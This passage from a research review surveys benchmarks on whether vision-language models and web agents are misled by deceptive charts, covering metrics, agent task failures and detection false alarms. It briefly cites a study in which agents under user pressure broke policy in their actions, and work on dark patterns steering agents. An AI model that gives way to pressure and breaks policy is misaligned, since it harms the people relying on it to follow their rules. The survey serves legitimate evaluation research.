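A low score can also come from a model that hardly responds to the chart. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the smallest model has the best overall score. On truncated and dual axes, its Deception Score is exactly 0 and the signed-rank test has no result, as happens when a model gives the same answer to both charts in every pair. It may have read all 200 of those pairs consistently, but its other results make that unlikely. A table of each model's errors on the clean charts would separate consistent reading from unresponsiveness, since a model that always picks the same option also gets many clean charts wrong.

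The two studies agree on inverted axes and, more loosely, on most other misleaders:

| Misleader | Models shifted, 2025 | Models shifted, 2026 | Deception Scores, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.18 to 2.61 |
| Aspect ratio | 9 | 1 | −0.07 to 0.30 |
| Truncated axis | 7 | 7 | −0.09 to 0.66 |
| Sizes out of proportion | 6 | 5 | −0.26 to 0.62 |
| Dual axis | 5 | 5 | −0.17 to 0.25 |
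| 3D effects | 3 | 4 | −0.06 to 0.09 |
| Unsuitable chart type | 3 and 8 (two categories) | 6 | −0.17 to 1.80 |
| Confusing map colours | not tested | 6 | −0.15 to 0.41 |

A dual axis significantly shifted five models' answers in 2026 but never added more than a quarter of a point of error. Unsuitable chart types, such as a line drawn between unrelated categories, added little error for most models but a lot for the two largest Qwen models (1.58 and 1.80).

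### Why aspect ratio mattered less in 2026

The two studies differ most on aspect ratio, which shifted nine models in the first study and only GPT-4o in the second. The change in models cannot fully explain this difference. Eight of the ten models in the second study were new, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were in both, and both shifted less in the second (GPT-4o's z went from −3.25 to −2.04 and Gemini's from −2.97 to −1.18).

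A change in the charts probably explains part of it. VisDeception has 50 line charts that exaggerate a trend by stretching the frame and 50 that play it down by flattening it. The signed-rank test measures whether answers shift consistently in one direction, so if stretching raises a model's ratings and flattening lowers them, the two effects cancel. The example in the 2025 paper is a flattened chart of inflation, and GPT-4o-mini's z of −7.41 in that study means its answers moved overwhelmingly one way. That study's charts may therefore have distorted most trends in the same direction.

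Cancellation also explains an odd result for inverted axes. GPT-4o's Deception Score for these charts is almost 2, yet its z is only −3.12, much weaker than in 2025. Inverting the axis makes rising lines seem to fall and falling lines seem to rise, so in a set with both, a model could reverse many trends and still show only a small overall bias.

But cancellation cannot be the full explanation. The Deception Score counts an error in either direction whenever the model was right about the clean chart, and the scores for aspect ratio were also low, at 0.07 or less for seven of the ten models.

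The answer options may also have changed. VisDeception's question about inverted axes defines each option by how much of the vertical axis the line covers. A "moderate increase", for example, covers at least 25% but less than 75%. Changing a chart's aspect ratio doesn't change this percentage. If the question about aspect ratio used the same definitions, a model could answer it from the axis labels and ignore the slope. Neither paper prints the options for its aspect-ratio question, so this is conjecture.

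The results for truncated bars support the same conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which changed at least 32 answers in 2025, had a z of −0.26 and a Deception Score of −0.01 in 2026. In VisDeception, the correct option depends on the percentage difference between the bars, which a model can calculate once it has read their values. The charts also differ, since a quarter of the new ones omit a section from the middle of the axis and another quarter truncate a horizontal axis.

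If precise options did reduce the effect, the 2026 test partly measures whether a model can do a calculation that the question specifies. That skill is useful, but it is different from having an undistorted impression, as the readers in Correll and colleagues' study showed.

### When a changed answer is not deception

A model's answer can change for reasons other than deception. In 2025, Mahbub and colleagues ran each model at its default settings, which usually include some randomness, so a model might give two different answers to the same chart. Random changes go in both directions, and the signed-rank test allows for them across 100 pairs, but it can't identify which individual changes were random. Showing each clean chart twice would measure how often answers change at random, and that rate could be subtracted from the observed rate of change.

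A misleading chart can also move a model's answers closer to the correct ones, which gives a negative Deception Score. In Mahbub and colleagues' 2026 results, Qwen3-VL 2B's answers shifted strongly on charts with sizes out of proportion (z = −4.17), but its Deception Score was −0.26. Gemma 3 12B's answers shifted significantly on truncated axes, and its score was also slightly negative. The most likely reason is that these models misjudge clean charts too, and the distortion happens to shift their answers in the opposite direction from their usual error. The 2025 method would have counted both models as misled.

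The Deception Score fixes this problem but ignores the direction of an error. Suppose the correct option for a truncated bar chart is 3, and a model chooses it on the clean chart. Choosing 5 on the misleading chart would repeat the exaggeration and choosing 1 would overcorrect for it, but either answer adds two points to the score. If the correct option is instead 4, a model that moves from 3 on the clean chart to 5 on the misleading one scores zero, although the truncated axis may have shifted its answer two points in the misleading direction.

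Some misleaders also make a chart harder to read without suggesting anything false. A quarter of VisDeception's colour maps use a rainbow scale, and more than a third use nearly identical shades. A model that can't tell two shades apart may make as large an error as one that reads a trend backwards, but it hasn't adopted the false impression that a misleading chart is meant to create.

The wording of a question can also matter. VisDeception asks about inverted charts, "How would you describe the overall trend of the line?" The line does go down on the page, so a model that answers "moderate decrease" may have described the drawing correctly but failed to translate it into the data. The answer still repeats the distortion, because a user would come away with the wrong trend. A question about sales or deaths would be harder to interpret as a question about the drawing.

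### Wrong answers that match the misleader

A multiple-choice test can record whether an error matches the distorted impression if one of the wrong options is the conclusion that the misleader suggests. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this design in its benchmark, Misleading ChartQA, which has 3,026 questions covering 21 misleaders and 10 types of chart. Visualisation experts wrote an initial question for each of 60 combinations of misleader and chart type, and GPT-4o generated variations by altering the data, the appearance of the chart and the question. The experts and twenty doctoral students then removed faulty items.

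The published version covers 24 models. An earlier version tested 16 on a random fifth of the questions, and split their answers as follows:

| Model | Correct | The option the misleader suggests | Other wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.4% | 25.4% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31.1% | 25.5% | 43.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.2% | 29.5% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 38.4% | 26.7% |
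| InternVL2.5-78B | 48.0% | 32.0% | 20.1% |

The three proprietary models in this table have similar accuracy but make quite different errors. GPT-4o chose the misleader's option more often than the correct one, and far more often than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the misleader's option no more often than chance, and most of its mistakes were unrelated to the misleader. Judged by accuracy alone, these two models would look almost equally easy to deceive. GPT-4o's result calls for some caution because it helped write and check the questions, which could have made them easier or harder for it.

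Inverted scales stood out again, with the 16 models choosing the reversed reading 66.9% of the time, the correct one 24.5% and any other option 8.6%. For altered axis ranges, a category that includes truncation, they chose the distorted reading 33.3% of the time and other wrong options 37.7%, so much of the difficulty may have been ordinary misreading. Where the sizes of marks did not match the data, only 18.6% of answers gave the distorted reading.

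Mahbub and colleagues object that Misleading ChartQA has no clean version of each chart, so it cannot show how a model would have answered without the misleader. The labelled options partly address this objection. If a model simply could not read a chart, its errors should be spread across all the wrong options, but on inverted scales they were not. However, the misleader's option is often the most plausible wrong answer, so a model might choose it on a clean chart too. With both paired charts and labelled options, researchers could count how often a model answers correctly on the clean chart but chooses the misleader's option on the misleading one.

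Results from different methods together give good evidence that most of the tested models repeated the false trend in charts with inverted axes. Inverting the axis changed nearly every model's answers and made them much less accurate, and on a separate set of charts, most errors were reversals. The evidence on truncated axes is weaker. Models' ratings shifted in all three rating experiments, but the added error in VisDeception was small for several models and practically zero for both Gemini models.

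### Descriptions in the model's own words

People often ask a model to summarise a chart, or to write alt text (a description that screen readers read aloud to blind users). In the benchmarks above, models instead choose from a fixed set of answers or give a single number or ranking. How far the results apply to free-form descriptions probably depends on the misleader.

A model that gets the direction of a trend wrong in a multiple-choice answer will probably repeat the error in a summary, because a summary of a line chart normally starts by saying whether the line rises or falls. A model that chooses "moderate decrease" from a list is unlikely to write "increase" in a sentence. Mahbub and colleagues show one such case from 2025, in which GPT-4o explained its answers in words and inferred a decreasing trend from an inverted chart of rising values.

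Exaggeration is harder to predict. Answer options with numerical limits give a model a reason to calculate that sales rose by 10%, whereas a model asked for a summary has to choose between "rose slightly" and "surged" without a definition of either. Tests with fixed options may therefore understate how often models exaggerate. They could also overstate it, because a model that writes freely can give both values and mention where the axis starts.

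The Deception Score could measure this if people who saw only a model's descriptions of each VisDeception pair answered the original seven-point question. The added error in their answers would show how much of a false impression the descriptions gave them. Strong wording such as "surged from 50 to 55" would count against a model only if it misled readers. Mahbub and colleagues (2026) list the effect of models' misleading answers on human readers among the questions for future work.

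The age of the models limits all of these results. The newest models in VisDeception, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Qwen3-VL family, came out in 2025, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Models that did well on ordinary chart questions could still reverse a trend when the axis was upside down, but the scores do not measure how often models released in 2026 do so. The large gap between the Gemini models and the other eight on inverted axes suggests that the error was already avoidable in 2025.

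## Whether agents act on misleading charts

An agent is a model that takes actions in software, such as clicking links and submitting forms, to complete a task for a user. Suppose a company tells an agent to check a sales dashboard and double the next stock order if sales have risen by more than half. The dashboard shows bars at 50 and 55 on an axis that starts at 45, so the second bar is twice as tall as the first although sales rose by only 10%. An agent that compares the bars' heights will double the order, and the company may not notice the mistake until the goods arrive.

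Testing a model's answers does not show how often an agent will act on a misleading chart. Actions often depend on a threshold, so an agent that reads the 10% rise as 20% still orders correctly, while one that reads it as 100% does not. Answers and actions can also differ for other reasons. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) studied agents under pressure from users and found that the stronger models' tendency to give way in their answers did not predict whether they broke policy in their actions. The study did not involve charts, but its finding is a reason to test actions separately.

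### Pairs of tasks that differ only in the chart

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*. Their benchmark, MisVisAgentBench, has 140 tasks, each in two versions that differ only in the chart. The agent starts on a page that describes the task, opens a dashboard with the chart, then goes to a form, picks an option from a menu and submits the form. At each step the model receives a screenshot and a summary of the page's text and controls, and returns one action.

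The tasks imitate office work. The agent may have to decide which region gets priority, whether a case counts as high-risk, how to respond to a trend in demand, or whether the evidence is enough to approve a claim. Every task has three possible actions: the expected action, which the data support; the misleading action, which the misleader suggests; and an irrelevant action, which is a valid choice but does not resolve the decision. A program scores the submitted option against a key stored outside the pages the agent can see.

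The researchers started with 508 misleading charts, mainly from the 2025 benchmark by Mahbub and colleagues and from Misleading ChartQA by Chen and colleagues. They kept those whose correct reading could be recovered and whose misreading could plausibly lead to an action, then made a clean version of each by removing the misleader. Because most of the charts come from earlier benchmarks, the results add new evidence about actions but do not independently establish which misleaders are dangerous. They also cannot show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers selected charts that could cause a wrong action.

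Few of the pairs have truncated axes. Misleading annotations account for 34 pairs and cherry-picked data for 26. Another 19 have an inverted or otherwise unconventional scale direction, 17 an unsuitable scale function, 15 marks out of proportion and 14 a dual axis. Only 12 have a badly chosen axis range, the category that includes truncation. The other three misuse cumulative values or are too small to read easily. The researchers report results by model, not by type of misleader, so readers can learn little about any one type from the overall scores.

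### What the measures count

For task i, let Cᵢ be 1 if the agent succeeds with the clean chart and 0 if it fails, and let Mᵢ be the same for the misleading chart. N is the number of tasks, 140. The main score is paired robust accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in both versions:

paired robust accuracy = (number of tasks with Cᵢ = 1 and Mᵢ = 1) ÷ N

A second measure isolates the harm done by the chart. The conditional attributable failure rate is the share of tasks solved with the clean chart that the same agent fails with the misleading one:

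attributable failure rate = (number of tasks with Cᵢ = 1 and Mᵢ = 0) ÷ (number of tasks with Cᵢ = 1)

Claude Opus 4.8 solved 119 of 140 tasks with the clean chart and failed 48 of those 119 with the misleading one. Its attributable failure rate is 48 ÷ 119, or 40.3%. It solved the other 71 with both charts, which gives a paired robust accuracy of 71 ÷ 140, or 50.7%. Paired robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attributable failure rate. An agent can therefore score low on it because misleading charts cause it to fail or because it fails many tasks even with clean charts.

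### Success falls by 34 points

Average success across the thirteen models was 77.4% with clean charts and 43.2% with misleading ones.

| Model | Clean chart | Misleading chart | Attributable failure rate | Paired robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% | 40.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 51.4% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.9% | 48.6% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
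| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.1% | 45.0% | 48.4% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 48.6% | 43.7% | 41.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 76.4% | 42.1% | 47.7% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 77.9% | 39.3% | 51.4% | 37.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 71.4% | 44.3% | 47.0% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 37.1% | 55.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 36.4% | 59.0% | 34.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.7% | 45.0% | 43.5% | 34.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.9% | 41.4% | 49.5% | 34.3% |
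| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 76.4% | 28.6% | 63.6% | 27.9% |

The top two models are only two tasks apart, too close to rank. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 117 tasks with clean charts, but with misleading charts GPT-5.5 failed 69 of its 117 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 48. Resistance to misleading charts can evidently improve while accuracy with clean charts stays the same. Across all thirteen models, accuracy with clean charts had almost no correlation with the share of those solved tasks that a model still solved with misleading charts (r = −0.07), although thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

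The fall in overall accuracy can make a model look more robust than it is. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the smallest fall, 15.7 points, but with misleading charts it failed 37 of the 85 tasks it had solved with clean charts. It also solved 15 tasks only with the misleading chart, which partly offset those failures in the overall figure.

### One wrong choice and its correction

In one task, the agent must find the largest source of a city's water supply and send that source's record for further review. On the misleading chart, Surface water is the correct choice because it has the largest label, 41.2%. Groundwater is the misleading choice because its bar is the tallest, although it is labeled 29.8%.

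Li and colleagues reconstruct a run by Claude Opus 4.7. The model opened the dashboard and then the form. With its second click, it wrote that the labels did not match the bar heights and that it would trust the labels. It then selected Groundwater, commenting that this bar was the tallest. One step later, it listed the two percentages and changed the selection to Surface water. It selected Surface water twice more, without effect, and submitted the form.

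The model had thus noticed the misleader before it chose the wrong option. The form let it revise its choice, but an interface that acted on the first click would not have. Three other runs in the paper also succeeded. In one, the model followed rising case numbers despite a title that said they were falling. Eight of the thirteen models took the misleading branch on that task. The researchers picked all four runs because they succeeded, so these cases do not show how often agents recover.

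Visible hesitation was rare in the wider set. The researchers measured it with a decision instability score:

decision instability = b + u + 2v + 3h

Here b is the number of steps beyond the shorter run of the pair, u counts repeated selections of an option, v counts switches between options, and h is 1 if the agent runs out of steps while still deciding. The misleading chart raised this score by 0.78 on average and added 0.20 browser steps. The score rose by two or more, the weight of a single switch, in only 195 of 1,820 pairs of runs. At least 494 of the 689 attributable failures therefore came without an increase that large, so a supervisor who watched for hesitation would miss most of them.

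### Redirected or just confused

In 616 of the 689 attributable failures (89%), the agent submitted the option the misleader suggested. It chose an irrelevant option in 25 and ran out of steps in 48. Li and colleagues conclude that misleading charts systematically redirect agents rather than simply disrupting them.

The 89% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. An agent can often rule out an irrelevant option without understanding the chart, because that option doesn't resolve the decision. If it then chose at random between the other two, all its errors would still follow the misleading branch.

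The paper gives no score for random choice and does not state how many options each form had. If each form had three options, one per branch, an agent choosing at random would succeed in 33% of tasks in either version and in 11% of pairs. An agent choosing at random between only the two relevant options would succeed in 50% of tasks and 25% of pairs. Every model succeeded in more than 50% of tasks with clean charts, but only Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so with misleading charts.

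Agents failed 689 tasks only with the misleading chart and 67 only with the clean one. If agents had chosen at random with both charts, these numbers would be about equal, so random choice alone cannot explain the fall in success. But the misleading charts could have made agents choose at random. Agents lost 48.9% of the tasks they had solved with the clean chart, and random choice between two options would have lost them half. The misleading charts could therefore have reliably misled agents on about half of these tasks, or left them unable to decide on nearly all of them.

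A later experiment in the same paper suggests that GPT-5.4's errors, at least, are consistent. The model attempted every misleading task twice, once with extra guidance that made little difference overall, and the outcome was the same on 103 of 140 tasks. It had failed 28 tasks in its first set of runs with clean charts. If it had also failed those 28 both times with misleading charts, and had a 50% chance of success in each attempt at the other 112, the outcomes would have matched on only about 84 tasks. Repeated runs of the other models would show whether they are as consistent. It would also help to know how often agents chose the misleading option with the clean chart, where nothing in the drawing favoured it.

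### Whether the right action was recoverable

A wrong action counts against an agent only if the misleading chart still contained enough information to act correctly. Two postdoctoral researchers and two doctoral students checked this for every task. In the water task, the printed percentages are enough. A chart with cherry-picked data leaves out relevant figures, so the agent has to recognise that the evidence is too narrow. In one such run, the correct action was to ask for a review of the wider population, because the chart covered only a few monitoring sites. The task whose chart is too small to read easily is harder to defend as a fair test.

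The paper reports no human score, so it is unclear how many people would have chosen correctly. In CALVI and CHARTOM, readers answered fewer than half of the questions about misleading charts correctly, so most people can miss the correct reading even when the chart allows one.

The agents also had no way to warn the user that a chart was misleading, even if they noticed and submitted the right option. The form in the water task includes an optional note field, but the agents could only click, select from a menu and finish, so they could not type in it.

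### A warning and a checklist

Li and colleagues tried two defences that rely on instructions. The first was a general warning that the dashboard might contain a misleading visualisation, with an instruction to check axes, scales, labels and values before acting. With this warning, six proprietary models raised their average success on misleading charts from 40.8% to 45.6%, closing about an eighth of the gap to the 76.4% they reached on clean charts. GPT-5.5 improved substantially, but several others barely changed or did worse.

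The researchers added the warning only to tasks with misleading charts, so they did not test whether it makes agents distrust sound charts, the main drawback one would expect from telling an agent to look for deception. The results also don't seem to cover the strongest agents. The averages without the warning match only one set of six proprietary models from the main test, and that set excludes Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

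The second defence was a seven-step playbook. Its steps included identifying the exact comparison required, inspecting the axes and labels, and following the printed numbers if they conflicted with the look of the chart. GPT-5.4 ran all the tasks with and without the playbook in CUGA, a program that turns a model's output into browser actions. With the playbook, successes rose from 57 to 60 of 140 on misleading charts and from 112 to 116 on clean charts, so the gap between them did not narrow.

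With the playbook, GPT-5.4 solved 20 misleading tasks that it had failed without it, and failed 17 that it had solved, for a net gain of three (p = 0.74). With 37 changed outcomes, only a net gain of 13 or more tasks would have reached the usual threshold for significance, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The experiment also tested the playbook only as advice in the agent's instructions, and the agent could still submit a choice without making the checks.

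### Newer agents, harder dashboards and real cases

The thirteen models do not include Claude Fable 5 or the GPT-6 family, and there seems to be no published test of how those models act on misleading charts. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (2026) reports that the best score on its hardest condition rose from 9% in March 2025 to about 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 was also among the top three there, yet with misleading charts it failed 40% of the MisVisAgentBench tasks that it could solve with clean ones. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a high score for reading unexpected plots does not guarantee sound actions.

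Agents can fail in other ways on real dashboards. MisVisAgentBench presents one chart on a short, fixed route, and GPT-5.4 needed about five browser actions per misleading task inside CUGA. *DashAct* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 142 real dashboards, where they had to set filters and select marks to find the evidence. The charts were not chosen to mislead, yet the best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, answered only 51.7% of the questions correctly. A wrong filter early on changes what every later view shows, so an agent may read the final chart correctly and still act on the wrong data. Interaction could also help, for example when hovering over a bar reveals its exact value.

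Misleading charts are one of several ways a web page can steer an agent. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) studied dark patterns, interface designs that push users into choices against their own goals, such as unintended purchases. Dark patterns steered agents to the bad outcome in over 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people. In MisVisAgentBench, misleading charts led agents to take the suggested action in 44% of the tasks they could otherwise solve. The two rates are calculated over different sets of tasks, so they do not show that charts influence agents less than dark patterns do. Charts may be harder to screen out because they contain no instructions or suspicious buttons.

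There appears to be no published case of a misleading chart leading a deployed agent to take a harmful action. The closest evidence comes from financial trading. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026) planted signals in candlestick charts, which show a price's opening, closing, highest and lowest values for each period. The models either ignored the signals or responded in the opposite direction to the one they implied. Such a misreading could lead to a bad trade, but the charts were artificial and no real money was involved.

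Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a project from October 2025 that gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. Early versions of the prompt listed market data from newest to oldest. Several models read them as oldest to newest, despite explicit notes on the order, and so misjudged the state of the market. Reversing the lists fixed the immediate error. The data were numbers in text, but the mistake resembles misreading an inverted axis, where a model assumes the usual direction and gets the trend backwards. Nof1 found the problem in trial runs and attributes no particular loss to it.

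Incidents of this kind could also go unrecognised. If an agent doubles a stock order, the order looks normal, and the company's records may not include the chart the agent saw. To trace the error, an investigator would need both the click log and a screenshot from the moment of the decision.

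## Whether models notice a distortion, and how often they raise false alarms

In the water-supply task, Claude Opus 4.7 remarked that the labels did not match the heights of the bars. Tests of answers and actions capture such remarks only by chance, so other researchers ask models directly whether a chart misleads. Tonglet and colleagues found that models on average do no better than guessing on questions about misleading charts, but a model that performs this poorly could still help a user by saying that something is wrong.

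A warning that a chart is misleading is useful only if the model usually doesn't give it for sound charts. A program that called every chart misleading would catch all the misleading ones without examining any of them. We therefore can't judge a model by the share of misleading charts it catches unless we also know what share of sound charts it flags.

### Recall, precision and the Matthews correlation coefficient

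A model can flag a misleading chart (a hit) or pass it (a miss), and it can flag a sound chart (a false alarm) or pass it (a correct pass). Researchers summarise these counts as rates:

recall = hits ÷ all misleading charts

precision = hits ÷ all flagged charts

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all sound charts

Blasilli and Angelini showed GPT-5.4 1,168 charts labelled misleading and 1,168 labelled not misleading. Its recall was 0.863 and its precision 0.564. A recall of 0.863 means 1,008 hits. If those hits are 56.4% of the flagged charts, the model flagged 1,787 charts in all, and the other 779 were false alarms:

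| Label | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 1,008 | 160 |
| Not misleading | 779 | 389 |

GPT-5.4 flagged 86% of the misleading charts, but also 67% of the charts that were not misleading. It flagged 1,787 charts in total. Picking that many at random would have caught about 894 misleading charts, roughly 114 fewer than GPT-5.4 caught.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four counts into one number:

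MCC = (hits × correct passes − false alarms × misses) ÷ √[(hits + false alarms) × (hits + misses) × (correct passes + false alarms) × (correct passes + misses)]

An MCC of 1 means every verdict is right, 0 means the verdicts are no better than chance, and −1 means every verdict is wrong. For GPT-5.4, the numerator is 1,008 × 389 − 779 × 160 = 267,472 and the denominator is about 1,157,000, so the MCC is about 0.23.

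A more common summary, the F1 score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It doesn't count the sound charts a model correctly passes, so a model that flags nearly everything can score well. Gemma 3 passed only 15 of the 2,336 charts, yet its F1 score was 0.668. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.558, although it was far better at telling misleading charts from sound ones.

### Told that a chart may mislead

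The weakest hint in these studies is a statement that the chart may or may not mislead. Blasilli and Angelini, whose study dates from April 2026, used it with 16 models, 15 of them open. The charts came from the COVID-19 posts that Lisnic and colleagues had annotated. Each model saw the chart with its caption, described it, drew a conclusion and then decided whether it was misleading. The MCC ranged from 0.04 to 0.23. These seven models show the spread:

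| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 66.7% | 56.4% | 0.231 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.9% | 28.9% | 63.3% | 0.215 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 86.8% | 74.5% | 53.8% | 0.156 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.9% | 91.6% | 51.7% | 0.142 |
| InternVL3.5 | 65.0% | 51.9% | 55.6% | 0.133 |
| Gemma 3 | 99.7% | 99.0% | 50.2% | 0.048 |
| Nemotron Nano V2 | 82.4% | 79.2% | 51.0% | 0.041 |

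Most of the models flagged most of the charts, whether or not they were labeled misleading. Gemma 3 flagged 99.4% of them. (The paper's text gives this figure as 99.7%, but that is the model's recall.) GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick have almost the same MCC, but GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of all the charts and Maverick 39%. GPT-5.4 might therefore suit someone who wants to miss as few misleading charts as possible, and Maverick someone who would soon tire of false warnings.

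The prompt may have encouraged this suspicion. It mentioned possible distortions and manipulations, and any model that called a chart misleading had to name the rhetorical techniques responsible, which the prompt defined. In a second run, the researchers asked about the author's intentions instead. The average MCC rose slightly, from 0.113 to 0.132, but some models' verdicts changed a lot. InternVL3.5 raised 606 false alarms in the first run and 390 in the second, while its hits fell from 759 to 599. That shift is too large to be random variation between runs, so the model's readiness to flag a chart depended partly on what it had to explain afterwards.

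Larger models tended to do better, and size correlated strongly with MCC in the second run (ρ = 0.83). But Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, more than twice as many as Maverick, still flagged more than nine in ten of the charts labelled not misleading.

Precision would be lower in a more natural mix of charts. Half of the charts in this test were labeled misleading, compared with 24% of the posts (2,373 of 9,958) in the collection they came from. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, GPT-5.4 would flag about 2,050 misleading charts and 5,060 others in the full collection, so 71% of its warnings would be false.

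### How far to trust the "not misleading" labels

Some of those false alarms may have been correct warnings. A post counted as not misleading if Lisnic and colleagues had recorded no error in it, but their method could miss deceptive charts.

Bad labels probably make GPT-5.4 look somewhat worse than it is, but they are unlikely to account for most of its false alarms. As a rough estimate, if a fifth of the charts labelled not misleading do mislead, and GPT-5.4 caught these as often as it caught the charts labelled misleading, then about 200 of its 779 false alarms would be correct detections. Its false-alarm rate on the remaining charts would still be 62%. For that rate to fall to a third, about 63% of the charts labelled not misleading would have to be misleading.

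For the misleading half of the set, Blasilli and Angelini could retrieve only 1,168 of 2,373 posts, because users had deleted or hidden many of the others and some downloads failed. If the most blatant posts were more likely to disappear, the remaining ones would be harder to detect on average.

To check their results on other subjects, Blasilli and Angelini also used 130 charts from VisLies, a gallery of deceptive charts that visualisation experts collect at an annual conference event. Gemma 3 flagged 99% of them and GPT-5.4 flagged 92%. The researchers attribute Gemma 3's result to indiscriminate flagging and GPT-5.4's to real detection. That is plausible, since 92% is well above the 67% of supposedly sound tweets that GPT-5.4 flagged. But every VisLies chart is misleading, so GPT-5.4's false-alarm rate on charts of this kind is unknown.

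InternVL3.5 flagged only about 30% of the charts in the VisLies gallery, compared with 65% of the misleading tweets in the first run and 51% in the second. The gallery consists largely of design violations such as truncated axes and 3D effects, whereas many of the tweets contain reasoning errors, often in the caption, so recall on one kind of misleading chart is evidently a poor guide to recall on another.

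### Given a list of misleaders

A list of misleaders is a stronger hint, because the model only has to check the chart against each item. Tonglet and colleagues gave VLMs such a list, with definitions, for Misviz, their collection of 2,604 real charts covering 12 misleaders. They asked each model to identify the misleaders present, told it that usually only one applied, and allowed the answer "no misleader". The paper appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, but its models date from 2025 or earlier.

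The researchers compared the VLMs with two other kinds of detector, a rule-based checker (or linter) and a classifier. The checker tests the data from a chart's axes against fixed rules. For example, it reports a truncated axis if a vertical axis starts above zero. The classifier is a neural network trained to recognise misleaders. The checker and one version of the classifier need the axis labels and their positions as data, so the researchers trained a model called DePlot to extract them from the image.

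The classifiers and DePlot were trained on synthetic charts, made by a program that can add a chosen misleader. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives 81,814 training charts, but the version of the paper with the results described here gives 57,665.

The detectors compare as follows on the test set's 2,077 real charts, 1,441 of which were misleading. The false-alarm rates and MCCs are calculated from the published recall and precision.

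| Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | MCC | Exact misleaders named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.3% | 39% | 84.5% | 0.61 | 53.6% |
| o3 | 90.1% | 32% | 86.6% | 0.60 | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.5% | 60% | 76.6% | 0.30 | 26.5% |
| Classifier with axis data | 92.0% | 71% | 74.6% | 0.28 | 12.3% |
| Rule-based checker | 20.4% | 27% | 63.1% | −0.07 | 6.6% |

Because 69% of the test charts are misleading, a program that flagged everything would have a precision of 69%. The classifier's precision is only a little higher, at 74.6%. The rule-based checker is slightly worse than chance on real charts, since it flags a larger share of the sound charts than of the misleading ones.

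The ranking is different on the synthetic charts. The checker's precision was 98.7%, so almost none of its warnings were false alarms. But it caught only half of the misleading charts, because it has rules for just six of the 12 misleaders. The classifier with axis data named the exact misleader in 69.5% of the misleading synthetic charts, compared with 44.3% for o3. Both systems depend on charts being drawn in a familiar style. DePlot was trained on charts made with a single plotting library, and real charts vary much more in design. When DePlot misreads an axis, the checker works from the wrong numbers, even if its rule is sound.

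This makes rule-based checking a good choice inside charting software, which already has the data and axis settings and can warn the designer before publication. A reader who has only an image does better with a VLM. Even with perfect extraction of the axis, a rule against axes that start above zero would wrongly flag line charts for which such an axis is the right design.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

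GPT-4.1 flagged 94% of the misleading charts in Misviz but named exactly the right misleaders in only 54%. Including answers that named some of the right misleaders and no wrong ones raises the figure to 64%. In another 30% of the charts, the model correctly flagged the chart but named at least one misleader that the annotators had not found. A user who relied on such a warning could distrust an accurate axis and still be misled by a distorted bar elsewhere in the chart.

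The researchers examined 30 of GPT-4.1's errors on real charts. In 14, the model misapplied a definition, for instance by reporting a dual axis because the chart had several lines, although they shared one axis. In 10 others, it misjudged the size of a bar or slice, a size it needs to compare with the printed label. Only two errors came from misreading an axis. On the synthetic charts, which often have many tick marks, misread axes caused 14 of 30 errors.

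One open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, was particularly unreliable when it warned about the best-known misleaders. The researchers had it label thousands of charts from the unannotated part of Lo's collection, then checked ten charts for each label by hand. The model was right about all ten charts it labeled as having 3D effects and nine of the ten it labeled as having uneven ticks. It was right about only two of ten for truncated axes, two of ten for inverted axes and three of ten for dual axes. Ten charts are too few for precise rates, but they show that a model with an overall precision of 77% can still be wrong in most of its warnings about some misleaders. When asked to draw a box around the misleading part of a chart, the model drew boxes that overlapped the correct ones by only 13% on average, measured as the shared area divided by the total area that the two boxes cover.

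GPT-4.1 scored an MCC of 0.61 on Misviz, far higher than the 0.23 that GPT-5.4, a newer model, scored on the COVID-19 tweets. The list of misleaders may explain part of the gap, but the charts differ too. Misviz contains only design violations, which are visible in the image, and many of its misleading charts come from websites where people post bad charts, so someone had already spotted the fault. Its sound charts come from a Reddit forum for attractive graphics, so a model could get some verdicts right by recognising that forum's polished style. Pairs of clean and misleading charts would remove this clue.

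### Naming misleaders that are not there

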